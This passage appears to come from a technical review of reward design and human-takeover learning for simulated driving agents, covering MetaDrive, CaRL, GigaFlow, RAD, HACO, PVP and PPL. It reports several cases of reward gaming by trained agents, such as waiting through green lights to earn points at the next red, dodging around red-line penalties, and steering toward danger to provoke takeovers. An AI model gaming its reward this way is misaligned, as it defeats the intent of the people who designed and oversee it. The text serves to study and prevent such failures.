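|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 300 | 13.5 | +10 | 323.5 | 10 |
| Runs off the road halfway | 150 | 6.75 | −5 | 151.75 | 0 |
| Crawls | 100 | 4.5 | 0 | 104.5 | 0 |

If the arrival bonus is the only reward term, the agent receives the same reward for both failures. Adding the other terms lets it learn within a few steps that driving forward increases its reward.

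The dense terms also change which failures score best. The car that runs off the road earns more than the one that crawls safely, because the penalty of 5 cancels only five metres of progress. A collision that leaves the car in its lane reduces the reward only if it slows the car down. In tests by Hu and colleagues, agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores the cost, reached the destination 71% of the time but collected an average cost of about 15 per episode.

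Discounting makes an accident matter even less. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in that study, the three cars' discounted returns from the start are about 100, 80 and 10. Running off the road halfway now loses only a fifth of the return, and the arrival bonus shrinks to half a point.

The progress term resembles potential-based shaping with a potential equal to the metres covered. Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the potential ends at zero. The simulator would therefore have to deduct the 150 progress points from the car that left the road and the 300 from the car that arrived. Only the speed terms, the +10 for arriving and the −5 for leaving the road would then separate the two cars. MetaDrive instead lets a car keep its progress points when it doesn't finish the route.

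### What the end of an episode gives away

The second car loses 5 points for running off the road, and it also misses the 167 points it could have earned on the rest of the route. Ending the episode is therefore a punishment even without a penalty. Lavington and colleagues rely on this in their simulator, which stops the episode when the car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, but subtracts no points.

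This can mislead researchers who replace the task reward with one learned from people. Suppose the learned reward is 1 at every step, whatever the car does, and a crash ends the episode. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 then gets about 10 points if it crashes after ten steps and 100 if it never crashes. It learns to avoid crashes, and the researchers may credit the learned reward for behaviour that came from the stopping rule.

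If the learned reward is −1 at every step, the incentive reverses and the agent does best by crashing immediately, however well the model ranks situations. The step penalty for the brain-guided robot could have this effect, while the pulse reward in the AirSim maze had the opposite one.

In 2020, Freire, Gleave and colleagues built *DERAIL*, a set of very small tasks that each test for one fault in algorithms that learn from human data. Two of the tasks expose a bias towards long or short episodes. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm whose learned rewards are always positive passes the +1 task without learning anything from the data, but it fails the −1 task. The reverse is true if the learned rewards are always negative.

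*seals*, a suite of environments from some of the same researchers, removes the hint by giving every episode the same length. In its versions of standard walking tasks, for example, the episode continues after the body falls over. A constant reward then gives every policy the same return, so an agent can improve only if the learned reward is higher for good behaviour than for bad.

Driving studies mostly keep episodes of variable length, partly because nothing useful happens after a serious crash. They could still measure the effect of variable length by training one extra agent on a constant reward and subtracting its performance from the other agents' performance.

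Agents can also exploit a positive reward through human takeovers. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2025) reports that agents given +1 for steps under human control learned to misbehave so that the human would keep taking over.

### Tests for a badly designed reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and Stone, who had introduced TAMER, worked with Allievi and other colleagues to examine the hand-written reward functions in published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They developed eight checks that need little more than the reward function's formula, and found flaws in nearly all the rewards.

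One check compares the reward's ranking of outcomes with a person's. Most people would rank a successful trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash. MetaDrive's reward formula fails this check because a parked car earns 0, while the car that runs off the road halfway earns 151.75.

Another check measures how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose a car completes the 300-metre route with probability p and otherwise runs off the road halfway. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

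$$323.5\,p + 151.75\,(1-p) = 0$$

Driving earns more than parking even when an accident is certain, so no accident probability makes parking the better choice. Someone who thought a car should stay parked if it ran off the road once in 100 trips, or about every 30 kilometres, would need to set the penalty at around 32,000 instead of 5.

With a penalty that large, an untrained agent would learn never to move, because it runs off the road on nearly every attempt. Designers keep penalties small so that the agent starts driving, but it can then earn more reward by taking risks that no passenger would accept. Measuring accidents with a separate cost signal avoids having to weigh them against the reward, but someone still has to choose how much of that cost to allow.

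Other checks test for loopholes, missing aspects of good driving, and unsafe reward shaping of the kind that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. Knox and colleagues also warn against tuning a reward by trial and error, because a reward that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another.

Roach's reward has several of these faults. It gives the car points for standing still at a red light, because the desired speed there is zero. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones, so some agents learned to wait through the green phase and collect more points at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues report that many agents eventually stopped doing this, but even fully trained ones approached green lights unusually slowly, presumably to catch the next red.

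### CaRL: paying only for the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with one based on a single quantity, the share of the route completed:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t, so a whole route is worth 100 points. On a two-kilometre route, 20 metres earn one point. The factors p_t, which lie between 0 and 1, reduce these points while the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A major violation ends the episode. T is an extra penalty, equal to 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise.

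The total reward is finite, so the agent cannot collect points indefinitely by waiting or driving in circles. The formula sets no desired speed or position, leaving the agent to discover how to drive. Discounting encourages speed by giving earlier rewards more weight, though the formula itself does not reward it.

It would still fail the ranking check, because a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns 0. The researchers kept T small so that the penalty would not discourage the agent from starting to drive. The agent learns to avoid collisions mainly because it loses the rest of the route when it crashes.

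That incentive disappears once the route is complete. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, each run lasts exactly 15 seconds, so an agent that finished early and had collected all its points would have no reason to avoid a crash in the remaining time. The researchers therefore added a constant bonus for every step the car survived in nuPlan, deliberately using the effect that *seals* was built to remove.

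Earlier studies had found such simple rewards too weak for roads with other traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that this result depended on the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm combines in one update. They measured performance with CARLA's *driving score*, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for violations. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores from five training runs.

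| Reward | 256 steps per update | 1,024 steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batch, agents trained on Roach's reward often stayed parked, because they could collect points for good position and orientation without driving. The researchers suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise help the agent stop doing this. Changing the algorithm's settings was enough to make a widely used reward ineffective, which is the failure Knox and colleagues warned about.

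The comparison between the two best scores, 38 and 34, is less conclusive because, with five runs each and this much variation, the gap could be due to chance. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it allowed much larger training runs. A slightly modified agent scored 31 with 10 million steps of experience and 64 with 300 million steps and 16,384 steps per update. The longer run took a week on eight graphics processors.

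The test was *longest6 v2*, a set of 36 routes with dangerous situations such as other cars running red lights. CaRL scored 64 and Roach, with its original settings, scored 22, but Roach had trained on only 10 million steps. The study did not train an agent on Roach's reward for 300 million steps, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from the reward and how much from the longer training. An agent that imitated a hand-written driving program scored 62. The program itself scored 73, helped by information about the test situations that a real car would not have.

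In nuPlan, CaRL trained on 500 million steps and scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements, and 90.6 when they reacted to it. No other learned driver in the comparison scored higher in reactive traffic, and no other learned driver without added hand-written rules scored higher in replayed traffic. A rule-based program scored 92.8 in replayed traffic and 92.1 in reactive traffic.

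CaRL shows that a simple reward can be enough, but its route-completion reward is not sparse, because the agent earns reward for every metre, as it does with MetaDrive's progress term. PPO may also make the task easier, because it sums the rewards that followed an action. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this reward might be harder to learn from with methods that learn action values one step at a time, as in the basic learning rule, but they did not test any.

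### GigaFlow: traffic made of copies

In *self-play*, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues applied it to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using the GigaFlow simulator. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic also drives better, so the agent meets harder situations without anyone designing them.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. Their reward follows GigaFlow's. The car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. It loses reward for colliding, leaving the road or crossing a red line. It also earns small dense rewards for moving, staying near the centre of its lane and facing the right way.

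The car can earn at most about 0.026 points from these dense terms in the 50 steps between two waypoints, roughly a tenth of the waypoint bonus. The positive part of the reward is therefore much sparser than MetaDrive's. But the route planner splits one long task with a rare reward into many short ones, so waypoints are only five seconds apart and a car driving at random has a fair chance of reaching the next one.

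Each simulated driver receives its own random weights for most of the reward terms, so some try hard to avoid collisions and others make little effort to. The policy takes these weights as input, so researchers can choose a driving style after training by setting them.

GigaFlow's results are the strongest case for learning to drive without human input. Sisask and colleagues cite its result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long self-play test, and list its CARLA scores beside their own. Their Transformer and Deep Sets agents differ in network design.

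| Test | GigaFlow | Transformer | Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |

The 92 is not comparable with CaRL's 64, because traffic in longest6 v2 is two to three times as fast as in the original Longest6.

Some causes of the low scores in Tartu's version concern the reward. The training simulator penalized the car for touching a red line at a traffic light, but each line covered only the lanes entering the junction. Some cars steered into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and went through on red. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator did not.

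The reward had no term for stop signs because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common. In 62% of 117 recorded violations, the car had no reason to give way to anyone. In 24%, it did give way, but before or after the sign. Only the remaining 14% were dangerous. A person watching might accept most of this driving, but the benchmark counts every case as a violation. GigaFlow had almost no violations at lights or stop signs. The researchers do not know why, since as far as they can tell, GigaFlow modelled lights in a very similar way to theirs.

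The Transformer agent trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets agent on 630, but the Deep Sets agent was not clearly better. More driving experience alone evidently did not reproduce GigaFlow's result. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's and had not trained on CARLA's maps.

GigaFlow also gives each agent exact positions, which a real car doesn't have. According to *Pictura* (2026), this kind of training takes billions of steps, which is feasible only in a simulator that provides these positions instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this limitation with a fast simulator that draws simplified images. *TerraZero* (2026) criticizes GigaFlow's use of synthetic maps and of agents whose vehicles all follow the same dynamics.

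### RAD: rare penalties and human driving

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a strictly sparse reward. It reconstructs thousands of real street scenes in three dimensions from recordings, so that an agent can learn from realistic camera images. The agent receives a penalty and the episode ends if it hits a moving or fixed obstacle, strays too far from the path a human driver took, or points too far away from the human's direction. At all other times the reward is zero.

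This reward does not depend on the car's progress, so the incentive to drive has to come from elsewhere. Because the simulator measures the car's distance from the closest point on the human's path, a car that stops on that path earns zero, the highest possible return, unless the replayed traffic hits it.

The agent first learned to imitate recordings of 2,000 hours of human driving. The researchers then alternated reinforcement learning with more imitation, and added *auxiliary objectives*. If the agent is heading for a collision with something ahead, these objectives shift probability from all accelerating actions to all braking ones. If an obstacle is on the left, they favour steering right. The agent thus learns from each rare penalty which way to change its actions, as well as that something went wrong.

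The researchers tested the agents on 337 scenes that they had held out of training.

| Training after the first imitation stage | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% |
| Both, 4 to 1 | 8.9% |
| Both, without the auxiliary objectives | 24.9% |

The last row is the most informative about sparse reward. Without the auxiliary objectives, reinforcement learning did no better than imitation alone; the difference of about seven scenes is well within chance. The drop from about 77 collisions to 30 with the full method is much too large to be chance. The evidence for the exact ratio of 4 to 1 is weaker, since a ratio of 8 to 1 gave only about 12 more collisions.

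Even the agent in the second row had started from human driving, so the study does not show what an agent learning from scratch could learn from the penalties. The other road users replayed recorded movements and therefore did not react to the car.

### When does sparse reward need a human?

None of these agents learned to drive from an arrival bonus alone. CaRL rewards its agent for every bit of the route completed, and the agent in Tartu receives a reward every few seconds. In RAD, where rewards were rare, the agent needed human recordings and hand-written directions for improvement. The results are therefore consistent with the claim that sparse reward calls for human help. They also show that driving along a known route does not have to be a sparse-reward task, because distance along the route is a good measure of progress.

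People also contributed to these agents without giving feedback, by drawing the maps, choosing the waypoints, writing the traffic rules and setting the penalties. Nobody can describe a task such as driving considerately in this way, so there may be no reward formula for training an agent to do it at scale.

Where a reward formula exists, whether to use it or a human depends on how hard driving experience is to collect. The table converts steps into driving time at ten steps a second, the rate implied by HACO's 30,000 steps in about 50 minutes. SAC is another standard algorithm, trained here on the task reward minus a penalty for collisions.

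| Agent | Simulator | Steps | Driving time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, with a human | MetaDrive | 30,000 | 50 minutes | 83% of trips completed |
| SAC | MetaDrive | 1 million | 28 hours | 82% of trips completed |
| CaRL | CARLA | 300 million | 347 days | driving score 64 |
| Tartu Transformer | Tartu map | 18 billion | 57 years | driving score 29 in CARLA |

The results in the two simulators measure different things, but the first two rows are comparable. With a human involved, the agent reached the same success rate in about 97% fewer steps. In simulation that is a modest gain, since a computer can run 28 hours of driving unattended, and an hour of a person's attention may cost more. On a real road it would be decisive, because SAC caused an average of 2,768 collisions during training and HACO caused 30.

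Human recordings can also keep an agent's driving close to what people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that agents trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers, so it adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. In RAD, the average distance from the human's path was 0.238 with imitation only, 0.345 with reinforcement learning only, and 0.257 with a mixture of the two. But the human style is not always the right one. Li, Peng and Zhou found that their human-trained agents drove slowly and gave way often, because people tend to brake when they rescue a car from danger.

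Comfort is a matter of style, and no simulator can compute it from its own rules. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for comfortable driving with CARLA's simulated cars, so they set wide limits on acceleration and turning. They acknowledge that the ride might be unpleasant in a real car. A passenger could compare two recorded drives and say which is more comfortable, without having to set a numerical limit.

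## Human takeovers in the MetaDrive driving simulator

HACO trained an agent to drive in MetaDrive from human takeovers, without the task reward. Agents can also learn to provoke takeovers, so every method that learns from takeovers needs some protection against this.

### Roads, drivers and scores

The agent controls the car's steering and acceleration. It observes its own speed and heading, its distance to the edges of the road, directions for the route, and 240 distance readings like those of a laser scanner. The roads contain moving traffic, parked vehicles, cones and warning triangles. Because MetaDrive can generate any number of maps, researchers can test agents on roads the agents have never driven. Li and colleagues trained their HACO agent on 50 maps and tested it without supervision on 50 others.

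A person sat at a steering wheel and pressed a paddle beside it to take over from the agent. Later experiments also used keyboards and gamepads. The simulation runs in real time at ten steps per second, which is too fast for a person to check each action before the agent carries it out. People therefore judge the agent by how the car moves.

HACO and most of its successors use the task reward only to score the finished agent, but the person still knows the task's goal. In experiments on a later method, Proxy Value Propagation, Peng and colleagues explained the success rate calculation to participants. The task's rules therefore influence the agent through the person's judgement, much as they did in Robotaxi, where the observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings.

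### EGPO: a trained expert as guardian

HACO's predecessor used a program instead of a person to supervise the agent in its main experiments. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (EGPO), Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) first trained an expert driving policy using the task reward and penalties for collisions. This expert then supervised a new agent, taking over whenever the agent chose an action that the expert would have been very unlikely to choose.

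EGPO's agent does receive the task reward. It maximizes its return while keeping the number of steps under expert control below a limit C:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C$$

Here π is the agent's policy, r_t is the task reward, and c_t is 1 if the expert is in control at step t and 0 otherwise. The algorithm enforces the limit by penalizing every step under expert control. It raises the penalty when there are too many such steps and lowers it when there are few. At steps under expert control, it also lowers the action values of the agent's choices and raises those of the expert's choices.

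Without the limit, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. The expert rescued it every time, and the agent collected the reward for the expert's driving. In tests without the expert, it completed no trips.

With the limit, EGPO agents completed 85% of test trips after about 200,000 training steps. The expert completed 86% but averaged 1.26 collisions per trip, compared with the agents' 0.56. SAC agents in the same study, which learned from the task reward and a collision penalty, completed 68%. Experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their own trips produced agents with lower returns.

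Peng and colleagues also set the task reward to zero, so that the expert's takeovers were the only signal. These agents completed 79% of trips, compared with 85% for agents that received the reward. With five runs for each version, the gap could be due to chance, so the agent may not have needed the reward once it had the expert. A preliminary test with one person as guardian reached 90% after 15,000 steps, but it used a single training map.

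### HACO: values and costs inferred from takeovers

HACO replaces the expert with a person and drops the task reward. Its objective has three parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\right]$$

The first part, Q, is a *proxy value* that replaces the ordinary action value. At every takeover step, training raises Q for the person's action and lowers it for the action the agent had proposed. The basic learning rule, without the reward, then spreads these values to other steps. H measures how varied the agent's actions are. Weighted by α, it encourages the agent to keep trying different actions as long as the person tolerates them. The last part, Q^int, is the expected total penalty for future takeovers.

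A takeover costs more the further the agent's action is from the person's:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{agent}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{agent}} \rVert \, \lVert a_{\text{human}} \rVert}$$

HACO assigns a cost to a human takeover only at its first step. Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the agent accelerates straight ahead, the cost is 2 when the person brakes, 1 when the person steers without accelerating or braking, and 0 when the person does the same thing as the agent.

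Li and colleagues chose a graded cost because takeovers often come late. If the agent drifts towards the kerb and begins to steer back just as the person grabs the wheel, a fixed cost would punish the correction, which is the same problem late feedback caused in Maze. The graded cost is close to zero in this case because the person steers the same way as the agent. With a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the agent learned to stay parked at the starting point.

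The formula compares the directions of the two actions but not their sizes. An agent that brakes gently when the person brakes hard therefore receives no penalty, even if gentle braking would have ended in a crash. The agent can learn the difference between gentle and hard braking only from the proxy value.

When the researchers removed the takeover cost, the agent drove towards the edge of the road, as it had in EGPO without the limit. Neither version completed any test trips. The researchers ran each version only once, but the failures were too complete to be luck.

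In the main experiment, the person was in control for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. An agent that imitated an hour of human driving, or about 36,000 steps, completed 1% of its test trips, compared with HACO's 83%. Human driving was evidently much more useful when it responded to the agent's own mistakes. But the person had to watch for the full 50 minutes, so takeovers greatly reduced the amount of steering but saved very little time.

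How people take over also seems to matter. When the person intervened less often but drove for longer each time, the agent completed only 40% of trips, though this result also comes from a single run.

### Proxy Value Propagation: how one takeover reaches earlier steps

HACO's proxy values have no fixed scale, because training keeps pushing the values of the two actions apart. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues presented in 2023, gives them fixed targets. At each takeover step, the value of the person's action should be +1 and that of the overridden action −1, so training minimizes

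$$\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_{\text{agent}}) + 1\big)^2$$

At every step, with or without a takeover, it also minimizes

$$\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

where a is the action the car actually carried out and s′ is the state that followed. This is *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods to which the basic learning rule belongs, with the reward removed.

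Suppose the agent is heading for a parked car and passes through states A, B, C and D, one step apart. At D, the person takes over and steers around the parked car. The discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiments.

| State | Action | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | steer around (person) | +1 | label |
| D | drive on (overridden) | −1 | label |
| C | drive on | 0.99 | 0.99 × the best value at D |
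| B | drive on | 0.98 | 0.99 × the best value at C |
| A | drive on | 0.97 | 0.99 × the best value at B |

Driving on is worth −1 at D, where the person takes over, but 0.99 at C, one step earlier. Thirty steps (three seconds) before the takeover, the value is still 0.74. The earlier values are high because they are calculated for an agent that takes the best action at D, and the person has shown that a good one exists. In the long run, the takeover lowers the value of only the overridden action. It also draws the agent towards situations the person has shown it how to handle.

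The steps before the takeover have low values at first and high values later. An agent cannot compare every possible steering angle, so in driving tasks the algorithm uses the action that the current policy would choose at D in place of the best one. Until the policy has learned to steer around the obstacle, that action is the overridden one, so driving on at C has a value near −0.99 for a while.

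Both formulas also apply to the person's action at D, because the car carried it out. If the next state's value is still zero because the agent has learned nothing about it, the second formula lowers the +1. This matters less when the person keeps control for a while, because the following states then have their own labels.

PVP does not penalise takeovers separately, which leaves the agent a small incentive to provoke them. In the example, driving on at B is worth 0.98, but drifting towards the verge would be worth 0.99 if it led straight to a state where the person takes over. The incentive is small because no label exceeds 1. If the person takes over as soon as the drift begins, the drift itself is labelled −1 and the incentive disappears, so the method depends on people intervening early.

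The −1 assigned to an overridden action has to be a value rather than a reward. Learning from a reward requires the state that followed the action, and the car never carried out the overridden action.

As the agent improves, takeovers become rare, so human feedback becomes sparse too. If a person had control for 2% of the recorded steps, an algorithm that sampled its memory evenly would mostly train on steps without labels. Peng and colleagues noticed that agents forgot how to pull away at the start of a trip, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes so few steps. PVP therefore draws half of each training batch from takeovers. Removing this rule lowered the success rate in CARLA from 73% to 33%. Without temporal-difference learning, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%, so most of the method's performance depends on spreading the labels to other states.

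### Results with real drivers

Five students with driving licences took part in the PVP study. Each first completed at least ten successful practice trips. The table compares PVP with HACO and with two standard algorithms that learned from the task reward and a penalty for collisions. PVP is built on one of these, TD3.

| Agent | Steps under human control | All training steps | Collisions in training | Test trips completed | Collisions per test trip |
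|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, wheel | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| PVP, keyboard | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| PVP, wheel | 10,300 | 40,000 | 12 | 81% | 1.54 |
| PVP, gamepad | 7,400 | 40,000 | 21 | 92% | 1.31 |
| SAC, task reward | none | 1 million | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| TD3, task reward | none | 1 million | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |

The agents trained by people completed about as many trips as SAC after 25 to 33 times fewer steps. But in the tests, all four had more collisions per trip than SAC or TD3. A person driving alone had 0.39 collisions per trip. The agents may have collided more often because a person who always steps in before a crash leaves them with little experience of dangerous situations.

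The difference in total training collisions is large, but much of it comes from the shorter training. Per 1,000 steps, PVP had 1.9 collisions with a keyboard and 0.3 with a wheel, compared with 1.7 for TD3 and 2.8 for SAC. This per-step comparison is somewhat unfair to the human-trained agents, because SAC and TD3 drove most of their million steps after they had learned the basics. A count of collisions in SAC and TD3's first 40,000 steps would be more informative.

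Peng and colleagues also derived a limit on how often the supervised car can do something the person does not want. If people fail to stop an unwanted action in a share κ of steps, make mistakes of their own in a share ε, and are in control for a share ψ, the discounted number of unwanted actions is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \varepsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

The limit is 0.47 when the rate of missed takeovers (κ) is 0.1%, the person's error rate (ε) is 1%, and the person drives 37% of the time (ψ). Missed takeovers count in full, but the person's own mistakes count only while they are driving. The limit applies to training and does not cover the agent once it drives alone.

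The test scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers evaluated the agent repeatedly for each training run and reported its best result, which favours lucky evaluations. Most of the other human-supervised methods in the study had only one training run, so their results may also partly reflect chance.

HACO's agents completed 83% of trips in the original paper. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO, its agents completed 36% with a wheel, 14% with a keyboard and none with a gamepad. The researchers attribute the lower scores to extreme inputs, since people tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it goes, and HACO's proxy values can grow without limit for such actions. But the original HACO also used 1,024 recorded steps per update, while the later version used 128. In CARLA, a change of this kind was enough to make an established reward fail, so PVP's advantage over HACO is less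 certain than the scores suggest.

Adding the task reward to PVP lowered the success rate from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive and from 73% to 47% in CARLA. The researchers suspect that the reward conflicts with what people want. Another possible explanation is that the rewards and labels differ in scale. A car that advances one metre per step earns progress rewards with a discounted sum of up to 100. If the same value function has to represent both this sum and labels of ±1, the labels have little effect on it.

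MetaDrive's task reward is dense, so these comparisons give no direct evidence about learning from sparse reward. The PVP study does provide some from one small task, MiniGrid's Two Room, in which an agent has to find a door, open it and reach a goal in the next room. The agent gets a reward of 1, and only at the goal. PVP solved the task, but DQN, which learned from the reward alone, failed. The person supervising the agent also had an advantage over a driver, because the game waited for them and showed the agent's next action before it happened.

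### Predictive Preference Learning: extending a takeover into the future

PVP spreads information from a takeover to earlier states. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL; Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends this to states the car would have reached if nobody had intervened. Once per second, the program predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, assuming the agent repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path leads into an obstacle, the person takes over.

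Early takeovers keep the car out of danger, but they also leave the agent without examples of what to do there. PPL fills the gap with a guess. It assumes that at each of the first four predicted states s̃, the person would still prefer their own action to the agent's. Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a_{\text{agent}} \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

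where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. The result is 0.69 if the policy finds both actions equally likely and 0.58 if it finds the person's action ten times as likely. A second term trains the agent to imitate the person at the states where they really took over. Each preference here concerns two actions in one state, unlike a choice between two recorded clips.

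In the parked-car example, PPL would also teach the agent to prefer steering around the car at four points beyond D. The guess that the same turn will work gets worse with distance, because a gentle turn that is enough at D may be too little just before the bumper. Accordingly, although performance rose as the researchers extended the preferences from two predicted states to four, it fell when they went much further.

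PPL agents trained with real drivers completed 76% of test trips after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them controlled by people. The experiment took 12 minutes. After the same number of steps, PVP reached 46%, with 4,900 steps under human control, and HACO reached 11%. Each figure is an average of five runs whose results typically varied by five to eight points, so PPL's lead is clear. PVP's earlier results came after four times as much training, so they don't contradict the 46%.

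PPL's lead could come from the display, since people who see the predicted path can intervene at better moments. To study the parts of the method, Cai and colleagues replaced the person with a trained expert that followed a fixed rule for taking over. PPL then completed 81% of trips with the guessed preferences and 42% without them. The guessed preferences therefore help even when the timing of takeovers does not depend on a person looking at a screen.

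PPL needs to predict the car's path. In the main experiments, the simulator supplied these predictions, which no real car could match. A simple formula for the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well, with 78% of trips completed.

### Learning from the task reward after the person has left

HACO's agents picked up their supervisors' cautious driving. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of such caution, in which a person stays behind a slow car when overtaking would be better.

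The method has two phases. The agent first learns from takeovers with a variant of PVP that predicts a distribution of returns, with an average and a spread, instead of a single value. As in PVP, the person's actions are labeled +1 and the agent's −1. In the second phase, a new policy learns from the task reward without human help. The program uses the predicted distributions to estimate confidence in the two policies and switches between them accordingly.

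Li and colleagues report that the method was safer and more efficient than conventional methods in simulation, and also tested it on real roads. The shift from human feedback to task reward resembles the one in DQN-TAMER. The second phase needs a task reward good enough to improve on the person's driving. Without one, the agent would have to stop after the first phase.

### Trained experts as simulated drivers

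To compare methods, researchers often replace the person with a trained expert, whose own training is easy to overlook. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) extended PVP with an imitation term and tested it in MetaDrive before moving to real robots. The human driver was simulated by a PPO expert that had trained for 20 million steps and completed about 80% of its trips.

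The new agent then trained for 40,000 steps without task reward. Agents that trained on the task reward for the same number of steps learned almost nothing. But the expert had trained on that reward for 500 times as many steps, about 23 days of driving, and its takeovers passed on what it had learned to the new agent. The experiment shows that the method can transfer a driving policy with few examples, but not that an agent can do without a task reward, because the expert was trained with one.

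The expert is not much use as a source of better driving either, because SAC drove about as well after one million steps of training with the task reward. A researcher who has that reward could train on it instead.

The rule for taking over is artificial too. In the mobile-robot study, the expert intervened whenever it gave the agent's action a probability below 0.05. Because steering is continuous, this number is a probability density, so the difference the rule allows depends on how widely the expert's preferred steering angles are spread. Suppose they follow a bell curve on a scale from −1 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the expert takes over when the agent's steering differs from the expert's average by more than about 0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is about 1.2, which covers most of the scale. The expert may thus intervene over a harmless difference when the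 spread is narrow, or allow a dangerous action when it is wide.

The expert in the PPL study used a different rule. It took over if the predicted path included a crash or left the road, or if the car was too slow. This is closer to what a person would do, but it means that the task's rules, which already shaped the expert's driving during its training, also determine when it intervenes.

Both experts also respond immediately, unlike the people Zhu and colleagues observed. This makes the task easier for methods that depend on early takeovers, such as PVP, than it would be with a person.

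The PPL experiments allow a rough comparison between simulated and human drivers as trainers. After 10,000 steps, agents trained by the simulated expert completed 81% of trips and needed 1,800 steps under the expert's control. Agents trained by people completed 76% and needed 2,900 steps under human control. The simulated expert thus gave a fair estimate of the final success rate but underestimated the human effort by more than a third. In the EGPO study, agents learned less from weaker experts, so the success rates may not match as closely when people drive badly or lose concentration.

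The tests with real robots used no expert of this kind and no task reward. A person used a joystick to supervise a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes. The robot learned from scratch, directly from camera images. Peng and colleagues compared it with a robot that had imitated about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, and ran 20 trials of each task.

| Task | Trained by takeovers | Imitation only |
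|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoid a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person who appears suddenly | 100% | 60% |

In a second task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person. It succeeded in all 20 trials in which the person turned sharply at the start, a movement that had not occurred in training. The imitating robot failed in all of them, probably because it had never lost sight of the person during the demonstrations and so had no example of how to find them again.

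These tasks are short, and the person could judge within a second or two whether the robot was doing well. They provide good evidence that takeovers can replace a missing task reward when mistakes show quickly. If a mistake had no visible effect for several minutes, the person would have no reason to take over when the robot made it.

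## Comparing pairs of driving clips: preferences when reward is rare

Unlike takeovers, comparing recordings doesn't require a person who can drive and react in time. A person watches two short clips of the agent's driving and picks the better one, and a neural network turns many such choices into a reward for every step. (Predictive Preference Learning applied the same idea to two actions in one state.) The agent then trains on that reward without anyone watching.

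### From a choice between clips to a score for every step

The network, or *reward model*, takes the state and action at one step and returns a score. The scores in the first clip add up to R₁ and those in the second to R₂. Researchers usually assume that a person prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the sums are 3 and 2, this is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

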